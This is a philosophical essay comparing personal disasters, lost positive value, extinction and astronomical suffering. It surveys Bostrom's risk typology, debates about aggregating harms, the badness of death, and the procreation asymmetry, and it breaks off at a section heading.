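# Comparing personal disasters, lost positive value, extinction and astronomical suffering

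## Four kinds of bad outcome and the terms needed to compare them

Some bad outcomes affect one person, some affect a whole species, and some consist only of good things that never happen. Philosophers disagree about how to rank them. This disagreement matters in practice because a government or charity that works on one kind has fewer resources for the others.

*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) compares four kinds of bad outcome. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, writes from a suffering-focused view, which gives more weight to reducing suffering than to creating a comparable amount of happiness.

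A personal disaster is something very bad that happens to one individual, such as a woman developing a disease that leaves her in constant pain. Knutsson takes the phrase from Raphael, who in 1981 applied it to experiences such as bereavement, serious illness and famine. A shortfall is positive value that someone could have created but didn't. Nothing bad need exist in its place. For example, a distant planet that could hold cities full of happy people might stay bare rock. Extinction is the end of a species, as when an asteroid kills every human being.

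Astronomical suffering is severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far, and a risk of it is called an s-risk. Daniel's introductory talk *S-risks* (2017) uses an example from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man wants a computer copy of a human mind to work as a virtual butler, so he breaks its will by making it experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. This is a personal disaster for one copy, and Daniel asked his audience to imagine it happening to an enormous number of copies.

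The categories overlap, and Knutsson thinks extinction can mostly be described in terms of the others. If billions of people die, he counts billions of personal disasters (provided death is one) and a shortfall in positive value. Any further loss might be the value of a species or culture as such, which he doubts exists. He likewise describes s-risks as very large numbers of personal disasters. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a separate loss will want to keep all four categories.

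Comparing these outcomes is useful partly because resources are limited. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead asks how important it is to lower the chance of extinction relative to the other good things that governments, foundations and individuals could do. He finds that the answer depends heavily on whether it is important that people exist in the future. Measures against one outcome can also make another more likely. Daniel observes that disaster shelters may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, do not change how the future goes if humans survive. If some of those futures contain astronomical suffering, the shelters make that suffering slightly more likely. The aims do not always conflict, though. Knutsson expects that preventing the most dangerous wars would help against all four outcomes.

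### Bostrom's grid

Daniel built his talk on a chart by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and so have several critics. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured the magnitude of a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. He then left probability aside and crossed the other two, with one example in each cell:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
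| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Scope is how many people are at risk, and intensity is how badly each of them would fare. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them, or irreversibly cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to.

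Personal disasters go in the bottom row, on the left or the right depending on whether the victim recovers. Extinction goes in the cell marked X. So does a large enough shortfall in positive value, because Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. Astronomical suffering goes there too, because no other cell fits it. Three of the four kinds are therefore in the same cell, and the grid provides no way to rank them.

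One problem is that the intensity axis stops too early. Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, which few people would regard as equally bad. Daniel adds a case beyond all of them, torture for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, which is arguably worse than a fatal car crash. His real-life example is hens in battery cages, whose lives he considers so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. In a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) conceded that, according to some theories of value, there are states much worse than death, so one could in principle extend the axis to "hellish severity". He then set the possibility aside, although such states are central for suffering-focused readers.

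Losses with no victim are even harder to place on the chart, because its axes measure how many people are harmed and how badly each is harmed. If the bare planet stays bare, the number of people is zero. Or suppose that everyone alive freely decides to have no children, and the last generation lives long and contentedly. Humanity then goes extinct, yet it would be hard to name anyone whom the extinction harmed. Bostrom's definition of global scope mentions "our successors", but in this case there are none. His 2013 article assumes that the value of a life does not depend on whether it already exists or has yet to begin. Readers who accept this assumption can count missing lives as losses on the chart, while those who reject it can count only the deaths of existing people.

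Another objection is that the grid makes great harms look small. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, notes that world wars and the enslavement of much of the world do not count as existential, and quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst past catastrophes are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom had said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that a decade-long Nazi-style Reich could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. This partly answers the charge of callousness, but he still uses humankind's recovery to decide which column a disaster belongs in.

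In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković added time to the grid, with a "transgenerational" row above "global". Torres objected in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015) that the lower three rows describe how far a harm spreads in space, while the new row combines space and time. This leaves no cell for a harm that affects one person or region but continues through the generations, such as a survivable mutation in one person's germline. Ageing is also hard to place, because it kills everyone, which makes it global and terminal, yet the human lineage continues. Torres also objected to a new "imperceptible" column next to "endurable", since a barely noticeable harm is one kind of endurable harm.

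As a remedy, Torres separated spatial scope from temporal scope and restricted "terminal" to death and extinction. The separation is a clear improvement, but the narrower definition of "terminal" makes the other problem worse, because a lifetime of torture that the victim survives now counts as "endurable", in the same category as a curable skin cancer. Torres did recognize the difficulty at the top of the scale, and wrote that it is hard to tell whether total annihilation is more or less undesirable than a disaster that people survive but that never gets better.

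### Three distinctions

People who agree about how many are affected and how badly can still disagree about what makes an outcome bad, so a better chart would not settle the ranking.

Being bad in itself is different from being worse than the alternative. A toothache is bad in itself, even if nothing better was possible. A quiet evening at home may contain nothing bad and still be worse than the wonderful party it made someone miss. An injection that hurts a child but prevents measles is bad in itself and better than the alternative. The bare planet resembles the quiet evening. Knutsson says there is nothing bad about it, and an opponent can agree and still insist that a planet full of happy people would have been better. Astronomical suffering resembles the toothache. Extinction resembles both, since going extinct will usually involve pain and fear, while being extinct, the state of the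 world afterwards, includes nobody who could feel either.

The badness of an outcome is also separate from the wrongness of causing it. When a landslide buries a hiker, the outcome is terrible, but nobody has done wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done wrong, although the outcome is fine. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better or worse an axiology, and an axiology alone does not determine what anyone should do. Someone can think a full planet is better than an empty one, yet deny that anybody has a duty to fill it or that anybody may expose others to agony to do so. This distinction explains some of the difference between Knutsson and Bostrom. In his 2013 article, Bostrom starts from the value of outcomes and derives a rule of thumb for action. Knutsson declines to apply any general theory such as utilitarianism and asks mostly which risks people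 may impose on one another.

Finally, an outcome can be bad for someone or bad impersonally. A broken leg is bad for the person who has it. Suppose that a fire destroys the last copy of a great poem that nobody remembers and nobody would ever have read. If this loss is bad, it is bad impersonally, since it is not bad for anyone. Knutsson mentions that people ascribe impersonal value to scientific progress and the flourishing of a civilisation, and he finds something morally problematic in achieving them through the severe suffering of individuals. Shortfalls raise the question of impersonal badness even when the missing value is ordinary happiness. A pleasure is good for whoever has it, but if that person never exists, its absence is bad for nobody.

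### Welfare, the total view and the person-affecting view

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. It can be positive, negative or zero. A life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, either because it contains nothing good or bad or because the good and the bad cancel out. Daniel's battery hens have negative welfare. Knutsson doubts that positive welfare exists. If he is right, zero is the best a life can reach, and the world cannot be missing any happy lives.

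On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. If *n* people ever live, with lifetime welfare *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, the value of the outcome is *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ. Bostrom (2013) uses a simplified theory of this type, in which two similar lives are worth twice as much as one and it makes no difference when a life takes place.

A toy world has ten people alive now and a thousand who will live later, each with a lifetime welfare of +5. In the personal disaster, one of the ten falls to −20. In the shortfall, only five hundred later people exist. In the extinction, the ten die early with +3 each and no later people exist. In the case representing astronomical suffering, the thousand later people each have −20.

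| Outcome | Sum of welfare | Loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| All goes well | 5,050 | – |
| Personal disaster | 5,025 | 25 |
| Shortfall | 2,550 | 2,500 |
| Extinction | 30 | 5,020 |
| Vast suffering | −19,950 | 25,000 |

Nearly all of the loss in the extinction row comes from the thousand missing lives; the early deaths contribute 20. Only the vast suffering brings the sum below zero, the value it would have if nobody had ever lived.

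The person-affecting view is that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On this view the shortfall counts as zero, because the five hundred people who never exist are not worse off. If we add up only the losses to particular people, the total for extinction is 20, slightly less than the 25 for the single personal disaster. Other numbers could reverse that order, but the shortfall would still count as zero.

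Vast suffering is a problem for this view. If the same thousand people would otherwise have lived happily, each is worse off by 25. But Knutsson argues that very different long-term futures would plausibly contain different people, in which case nobody in the bad future has missed a better life. Someone who still wants to call such a future bad can add the procreation asymmetry, the claim that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is not.

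### Why "disaster" and "risk" are already judgements

To call an outcome a disaster is to judge it. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Disasters* (O'Mathúna and Gordijn, 2018) places the word at the extreme end of negativity and reports that scholars, lawyers and aid agencies don't define it consistently. When aid depends on an event fitting a definition, the definition can affect who gets it. Researchers who think of disasters as sudden may also overlook chronic conditions. An event can have good effects and still be called a disaster, as with the 1931 earthquake in Napier, New Zealand, which led to Art Deco buildings that tourists now enjoy.

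"Risk" carries a judgement too. In non-technical use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it refers to situations in which some undesirable event may or may not occur. Hansson (2004) lists the most common technical senses in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, and his definitions use the words "unwanted event" even where risk means a probability or a statistical expectation. Bostrom likewise wrote in 2013 that what counts as risky at all depends on an evaluation.

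Bostrom's treatment of extinction shows how much the definition can matter. In 2002 he allowed that voluntary extinction would not count as an existential disaster if Silenus was right to tell King Midas, in the Greek myth, that it is better never to exist. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity's future or permanently removes most of its potential, and he no longer required the event to be bad all things considered. Under the later definition, a person can agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe and still ask whether it would be bad.

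Knutsson deals with the problem by putting "purported" before "risk" or "disaster" when he doubts the word applies. He would not call the lifeless planet a disaster, or its staying lifeless a risk. Someone who does call it a disaster needs to argue that missing happiness makes an outcome worse, and bad enough to deserve the word. Knutsson also needs an argument, because he counts a future with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones as a disaster, while a supporter of the total view might call the same future a great success. Daniel's version of the case is a universe in which a quarter is filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Deciding whether that universe is a disaster requires a view about how much suffering a given amount of happiness can outweigh.

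## Personal disasters and how many of them add up

The Canadian Red Cross, which Knutsson quotes, counts personal disasters by household rather than by individual, and gives house fires as a common example. The individual is a better unit for comparing outcomes, because one member of a household may escape a fire unhurt while another dies in it.

Raphael's examples, such as bereavement, are all things that someone lives through. Most people would also call an early death a personal disaster, although nobody lives through being dead. A woman who has been in constant pain for thirty years has suffered terribly, while a man who dies in his sleep may not have suffered at all. It is obvious why the pain is bad for her, but harder to explain why death is bad for him.

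### Why death might be bad for the one who dies

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death isn't bad for the person who dies. As long as a person exists, he has not died, and once he has died, there is nobody left for death to harm. His family will grieve, but he won't miss anything. On this view, a painless death at 20 is no worse for the person who dies than one at 80.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, replied that death is bad because of the life it takes away, a view called the deprivation account. He agreed with Epicurus that being dead is not unpleasant. Shakespeare has been dead longer than Proust, but has not suffered a greater evil as a result. But Nagel rejected the assumption that something can harm a person only by being unpleasant. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. If a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with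 the mind of a contented baby, he doesn't mind his condition, but we pity him because of the life he could have been living.

The Roman poet Lucretius raised a more troublesome puzzle. Nobody regrets the ages before their own birth, so why regret the ages after death? Nagel answered that a person who died later would have had more life, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. But Robert Nozick had suggested to him an imaginary case in which people hatch from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner. Hatching late would deprive them of many years, but they would hardly feel about it as people feel about death. Nagel concluded that his account probably left something out.

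*A blind life within the brain* (Persson, 2002) explains that, on the deprivation account, death is worse the earlier it comes if the life is worth living at every stage. Nagel compared Keats, who died at 25, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more, though Tolstoy's loss may also have been terrible. The account also implies that death does not harm someone whose remaining years would have been nothing but agony.

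If the badness of a death depended only on the future goods lost, a newborn's death would be worse than a 20-year-old's, which many people find hard to believe. Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account avoids this result by giving less weight to lost future goods when the person who dies has only weak psychological connections to the later self who would have enjoyed them. A newborn has almost no such connections to the adult it would become. McMahan writes in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* that death is generally a greater misfortune for a young adult than for a newborn.

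An example with invented numbers shows how the accounts differ. Suppose everyone would otherwise have lived to 90 and each year of life is worth one unit. On the time-relative account, an adult's next ten years count in full and later years count for half, while each of a newborn's years counts for a fifth.

| Age at painless death | Epicurean view | Deprivation account | Time-relative interests |
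|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With these weights, death at 20 is seven times as bad as death at 80 on the deprivation account and four times as bad on McMahan's. It does not follow that killing the older person is less wrong. According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McMahan holds that the wrongness of killing a person is not proportional to the good they lose.

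Some suffering-focused writers reject the idea that death is bad because of the life lost. An essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) considers the challenge that if death is tragic because it means less sentient life, it should also be tragic when nobody creates a new individual. The essay answers that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because consciousness ends, which happens every night when we fall asleep. A painless death would then be bad only because it frustrates preferences. Dying at 20 would usually be worse than dying at 80, but an 80-year-old with an unfinished novel might lose more than a 20-year-old with no plans.

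The comparison with sleep is weak, because sleepers wake up. Nagel pointed out that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. He also answered the challenge with the example of Beethoven, who had no children. That may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was not a misfortune for the children he never had. A death has a victim, so someone can think that death at 20 is a huge loss without thinking that people who never exist lose anything.

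### The case for adding up harms

A flood that kills a thousand people may be little more than a thousand personal disasters added together. Floods also destroy schools and governments, but this matters largely because more people then suffer. Knutsson accepts that many personal disasters together make a large-scale disaster, and that a disaster can be chronic and spread out in space. On this view, the ordinary deaths of a single year around the world could be as great a disaster as a war that kills the same number of people.

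This assumes that harms to different people add up. The usual argument is that everyone matters equally. If one death is bad, a second is just as bad. A thousand deaths are then a thousand times as bad as one, provided that each victim loses as much.

Adding up harms across people seems right when we can save either ten million people or ten billion other people from death. It gives a stranger answer when we can prevent either one person's torture or a billion mild headaches. If the torture is as bad as a hundred million headaches, the billion headaches are ten times as bad, and adding implies that we should prevent them and let the torture happen. Even if torture is far worse than that, some number of headaches will be worse still, as long as the torture's badness is finite and every headache is bad by the same small amount.

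People who distrust adding up harms can reach the same conclusion in small steps. It seems worse for a thousand people to suffer slightly milder torture than for one person to suffer the original torture, and worse again for a million people to suffer something slightly milder than that. After enough steps, we arrive at mild headaches for an enormous number of people. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then the headaches are worse than the torture. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the steps or deny transitivity. Norcross defended the corresponding conclusion about headaches and human lives in *Comparing Harms*.

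### Taurek's refusal to count

John Taurek thought we shouldn't add up different people's losses at all. In the main example of *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one.

But suppose David is your friend. Many of the same people think you may then give him the drug. Taurek found this hard to reconcile with a duty to save the five. An army doctor who owes the drug to five soldiers can't escape that duty by saying he likes somebody else better. If liking David makes it permissible to save him, there was probably no duty to save the five in the first place.

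Or suppose that the drug belongs to David. Taurek thought David could keep it without wronging anyone. If we told David that it would be worse for the five to die, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five, but it isn't worse for David, and none of the five would lose more than he would. If Taurek had no special concern for any of the six, he would flip a coin to give each an equal chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one. Sanders applies this reasoning to a choice between one person and ten billion, where it still implies a coin toss.

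Taurek's argument depends on the claim that if David may save himself, a third party may save him too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned this step using Taurek's own example of a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm may be allowed to keep it, but it doesn't obviously follow that we may save his arm and let the other person die, because the arm isn't ours. Morality might let people favour themselves without letting everyone else favour them too. Taurek had already argued that we may take the same interest in another person's welfare as that person does. This is plausible for a friend, but much less so for a stranger we have no particular reason to prefer.

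Taurek allowed numbers to matter indirectly. In his example, a coastguard captain should sail to the end of an island where most people are waiting, because all the islanders could have agreed to this policy before knowing where they would be. The policy would have given each of them the best chance of rescue. This justification fails if a minority always lives at the other end, since they would know in advance that the policy was worse for them.

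Taurek's view is more plausible for headaches. When a thousand people each have a minor headache, no one has a migraine, and he thought it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask one person to bear great pain so that each of them could avoid a small one. He did not claim that we must always help whoever has the most to lose, but he accepted that he would do so when the difference was large enough, as it surely is between torture and a headache.

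Deaths are a harder case for his view. If we must choose between saving ten million people and saving ten billion others, he would have us flip a coin, which seems a lot to accept in order to avoid adding harms. Comparisons between disasters often don't involve separate groups of victims, though. Suppose that one pandemic would kill ten million people, and a worse one would kill the same ten million and 9.99 billion more. "Worse for whom?" has an easy answer here, because the second pandemic is worse for the additional victims and better for nobody, so someone who refuses to add harms can still agree that it is worse.

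### Counting only comparable harms

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagined that equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To rescue him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

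If we add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones where he is. Most readers are probably meant to find this monstrous. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, was less sure that they would, and joked that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might act immediately. Even so, the example gives a reason to prevent the torture rather than the headaches, but it doesn't help us compare ten million deaths with ten billion, because there everyone stands to lose the same kind of thing.

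Limited aggregation treats the two choices differently. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more the help would benefit them and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this principle, we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

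In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) asks us to take each person's position in turn to decide which claims are strong enough to count against a graver one. If you could either save yourself from paraplegia or save a stranger's life, you would be allowed to save yourself. Your claim is therefore relevant to the stranger's, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. You wouldn't be allowed to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. By the same test, a billion headaches can't outweigh torture. But deaths are comparable with one another, so ten billion deaths outweigh ten million.

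This pattern seems to be popular. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, could take priority over a young adult's life. Another 31% would save the life over any number of either, and only 4% thought enough cases of either could take priority. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in this question were probably overrepresented.

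The difficulty is that a harm's relevance depends on who else needs help. Patrick Tomlin has raised cases in which adding people to both groups changes the answer. For example, suppose we can save either a million people from losing a hand or a thousand people from paraplegia. If a lost hand is relevant to paraplegia, it may be right to help the million. But suppose each group also includes one dying person. If paraplegia is relevant to death but a lost hand is not, the lost hands no longer count, and we should help the other group. It is strange that adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the decision.

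The small steps from torture to headaches cause a similar problem. Neighbouring harms on the list are comparable, so at each step we should prevent the milder harm to the larger group. But when we compare the two ends directly, we should prevent the torture. Defenders of limited aggregation have to accept that these priorities don't form a single ranking from best to worst. This makes the view awkward as an axiology, which is supposed to provide such a ranking, though I would not call the problem fatal.

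### Personal disasters as the reference point

Knutsson suggests that we treat reducing personal disasters as a reference point and ask whether any other aim is more important. One reason is that a personal disaster has a victim who is in severe distress or whose life has been ruined, and anyone who spends time or money on something else could have helped such people instead. For example, a proposal to create happy lives on distant planets has to be worth more than the treatment that the same money could have bought.

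His other reason is that we can often relieve personal disasters without creating much new risk. He separates the risks of trying to help, such as the side effects of a treatment, from the risks of succeeding. For example, someone who recovers from an illness might later develop a dangerous technology. But curing an older person's chronic joint pain, or preventing a devastating flood in their house, is unlikely to endanger anyone. The same is true of preventing the abuse of an animal that would exist anyway.

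Saving lives is more complicated, because survivors may harm others or have descendants who suffer. Knutsson adds that the surest way to spare someone every personal disaster is not to create them, although he acknowledges the objection that low birth rates may harm society. Readers who think most lives are well worth living will object to counting a prevented life as a success.

Low risk is a good reason to prefer one way of helping over another, but it doesn't show that the problem it addresses is the largest. Far more people may suffer in the future than are alive today. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings. The number is an illustration, not a forecast. But if harms add up, lowering the probability of such an event by one in a billion would prevent 10¹⁶ unhappy lives on average, which would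 do far more good than any programme that helps people now.

Limited aggregation may not block this argument. It prevents huge numbers of headaches from outweighing one person's torture, but the future victims could be suffering torture too, so their claims would be relevant and vastly more numerous. A defender of present victims could reply that each future being's claim should weaken as the chance of helping them falls. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing someone's agony might then be too weak to compete with the certain relief of someone else's. However, if we discount each claim before adding them, we may ignore a risk of immense numbers of people being in agony. Voorhoeve considers only decisions with certain outcomes, so his principle doesn't settle whether we should discount claims this way.

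Knutsson doesn't use the reference point to rule out work on the far future. He considers the objection that we owe more to a suffering being in front of us, because empathy requires us to respond to its immediate plight. He rejects this as an argument against a strong focus on astronomical suffering, but still thinks significant resources should go to suffering happening now.

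## Whether happy lives that never begin are a loss

Every personal disaster has a victim, but when a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, it is much harder to say who has lost anything. A shortfall can consist of billions of such children never being born, so if nobody loses in the couple's case, perhaps nobody loses in the larger one either.

### The procreation asymmetry

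Most people think that a couple who know any child of theirs would spend its life in agony have a strong reason not to have a child. Far fewer think that a couple who know their child would be happy have a reason to have one just because the child would enjoy its life, though they may have other reasons, such as wanting a brother for their daughter. The procreation asymmetry combines these two judgements. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, the philosopher Jan Narveson formulated it first, in 1967. His 1973 slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," expresses the second judgement. McMahan gave the puzzle its usual name, "the Asymmetry", in a 1981 article.

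The asymmetry can be a claim about duty or about value. Only the claim about value, that a world with more happy people is no better, implies that having fewer of them is no loss. Examples about couples are a poor guide to that claim, because most of us also think people should decide for themselves whether to have children. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, suspect that this belief accounts for part of the asymmetry's appeal. Respect for parents' choices would explain why the second couple may stay childless, but it doesn't settle whether an uninhabited planet would be better with people on it.

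### The person-affecting argument

The simplest argument that missing happy lives are no loss has two premises:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. Never existing is not worse for anyone.

On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If never existing is not worse for anyone, then an outcome is no worse just because some happy people never exist in it. Much of the view's appeal is that it treats welfare as important because people are important. Without it, we seem to treat people as containers for welfare. Thornley sets out the usual defence of the claim that never existing is not worse for anyone in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. If existing were better for you than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for you, which is impossible because you would not have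 been there for it to be worse for.

The reasoning used to support neutrality about creating happy lives also supports neutrality about creating miserable ones. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagined a man called Sam who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. If Sam never exists, there is no Sam for whom that is better. So if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, creating Sam doesn't make things worse, which almost nobody can believe.

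It also gives strange answers about which people to create. In another of Parfit's cases, a woman called Clare can have a child now who will die at 40 of a disease with no earlier effects. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, but not waiting would be worse for nobody, because the child she would have now could not have lived longer and will have a life well worth living. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Knutsson's point about very different futures is the same problem on a larger scale. If an energy policy changes who is born and later causes floods and droughts, it does not make the people who face them worse off, because they would not have existed without it.

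Some defenders respond by treating Clare's two possible children as one person and saying she should give that person the longer life. This gives the right answer, but as Thornley notes, it is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because the longer-lived child gains nothing compared with never existing.

### Benatar's asymmetry of pleasure and pain

The person-affecting argument needs a reason to treat pain and pleasure differently. David Benatar offered one in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which compares existing with never existing.

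| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| The person exists | Present, which is bad | Present, which is good |
| The person never exists | Absent, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thought the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing therefore spares a person everything bad in their life without depriving them of anything. He concluded that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains any pain, even a single pinprick in a life of otherwise pure bliss.

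His evidence was that the asymmetry explains other things people believe. We are sad to hear about suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. Parents can regret, for their child's sake, having brought it into a terrible life, but nobody regrets, for the sake of a child they never had, that it missed a good one.

The main objection is that Benatar applies two standards in the bottom row of the table. He counts absent pain as good even if no one exists to enjoy its absence, but counts absent pleasure as bad only if someone exists to miss it. If neither judgment required a person, absent pleasure could also be bad. If both did, neither absence would be good or bad when no one exists. His conclusion follows only because he treats the two cases differently.

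Even someone who grants Benatar all four cells can resist his conclusion. Absent pleasure could be "not bad" and still be worse than the alternative, like the quiet evening at home. Benatar replied with an analogy in which Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and has no capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, yet Healthy isn't worse off for lacking it. The comparison is fair if pleasure is valuable only because it relieves something bad, as quick recovery is. Knutsson, who doubts that positive welfare exists, could use the analogy. But most people think a good meal or a friendship is worth having for its own sake, and for them the analogy assumes the point in dispute.

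### Frick's conditional reasons

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that philosophers have failed to explain the asymmetry because they think of welfare as something to promote. On his account, our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on those people existing.

He compares this with promising. If you promise to meet a friend at noon, you have a reason to turn up, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. The requirement is only that if you make a promise, you keep it. You can meet it by keeping a promise or by never making one, and you fail only if you make a promise and break it. Similarly, if you create someone, you should see to it that their life goes well. You can meet this requirement by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and you fail only if you create a miserable person. We therefore have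 a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones.

Christoph Fehige made a similar claim about preferences in 1998. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) quotes him as saying that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". Peter Singer makes the idea more intuitive by comparing it to a ledger, where it is good to pay off a debt but there is little point in borrowing money just to pay it back.

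Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this account more plausible than its predecessors, but object that it works only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that amounts to the original one. One reason to suspect this is that many people think happy lives are good things the world should have more of, while hardly anyone thinks this about kept promises. It's therefore natural that our reasons to keep promises depend on our having made them. Comparing happiness to a kept promise contradicts what many people think about happy lives without giving them a reason to change their minds. Aaron (2022) also rejects the analogy, along with Frick's argument that the asymmetry follows if we help people for their own sake. Aaron doesn't oppose the asymmetry itself, and published a rival explanation of it a year later.

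### Broome's argument against neutrality

The intuition of neutrality, as Broome (2005) calls it in *Should We Value Population?*, is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. He shares this intuition and thinks that much of public policy depends on it. For example, when economists value a road safety scheme, they count the lives it saves but not the children and grandchildren the survivors will go on to have, although over time those descendants will far outnumber the survivors.

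We may be against adding somebody who will suffer terribly, and perhaps in favour of adding somebody whose life will be magnificent, but for a wide range of lives in between, our intuition is that adding somebody doesn't matter. Broome's argument that this can't be right uses only three outcomes. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Four existing people | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| No extra person | 5 each | Never exists |
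| Good life | 5 each | 3 |
| Better life | 5 each | 6 |

If 3 and 6 both fall in the neutral range, and "neutral" means "equally good", then "good life" and "better life" are each as good as "no extra person", and therefore as good as each other. But "better life" is better than "good life", because the same five people exist in both and the fifth is happier in "better life". So there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person leaves the world equally good.

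Defenders of neutrality can answer that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good". Broome illustrates this with Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, but they weren't equally good either, since a small improvement to one wouldn't have settled the choice. If adding a person is like this, both additions can be neutral even if one is better than the other.

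Broome then shows that neutrality of this type can cancel out other values. In a simplified version of his example, welfare is measured in years of life. In the first outcome, a man lives to 80 and a certain woman never exists. In the second, he lives to 80 and she lives to 30. In the third, he lives to 60 and she lives to 70. The second outcome is not worse than the first, since it only adds a person in the neutral range. The third is better than the second, since the woman gains more than the man loses and the result is more equal. So the third can't be worse than the first. (If the first were better than the third, it would also be better than the second.) Yet the third should be worse than the first, because the man loses twenty years and the only other change, adding the woman, is supposed to be neutral.

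Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" and thinks it leads to absurd conclusions about policy. He expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population for centuries. If the population change is neutral in this greedy sense, it can cancel the badness of the deaths, and we may be unable to say that global warming is bad.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes one reply, on which adding happy people is neutral only if no available outcome would have been better for them. When all three outcomes in the table are available, adding the person with the merely good life is then not neutral, so the first argument fails at the outset. But this makes the comparison between two outcomes depend on whether a third is available. Parfit rejected a similar proposal by Larry Temkin, arguing that saving ten people is better than saving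 five whether or not anyone is able to save them. How good an outcome is should not depend on our options, even if what we may do can depend on them. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, however, maintains that the intuition of neutrality survives if we interpret it correctly.

If Broome is right, adding a person nearly always makes the world better or worse, but he doesn't tell us which. The one neutral level might be zero, as on the total view, or it might be higher, in which case adding a mildly happy person makes things worse. He also allows that a couple might make the world better by having a child and still have no duty to have one. Economists' practice may be weaker evidence than he assumes. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we leave descendants out because we know so little about how their lives will go. When we do know something, as with genetic screening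 that prevents disabilities, we count the benefit to people not yet born.

### Counting only the miserable lives

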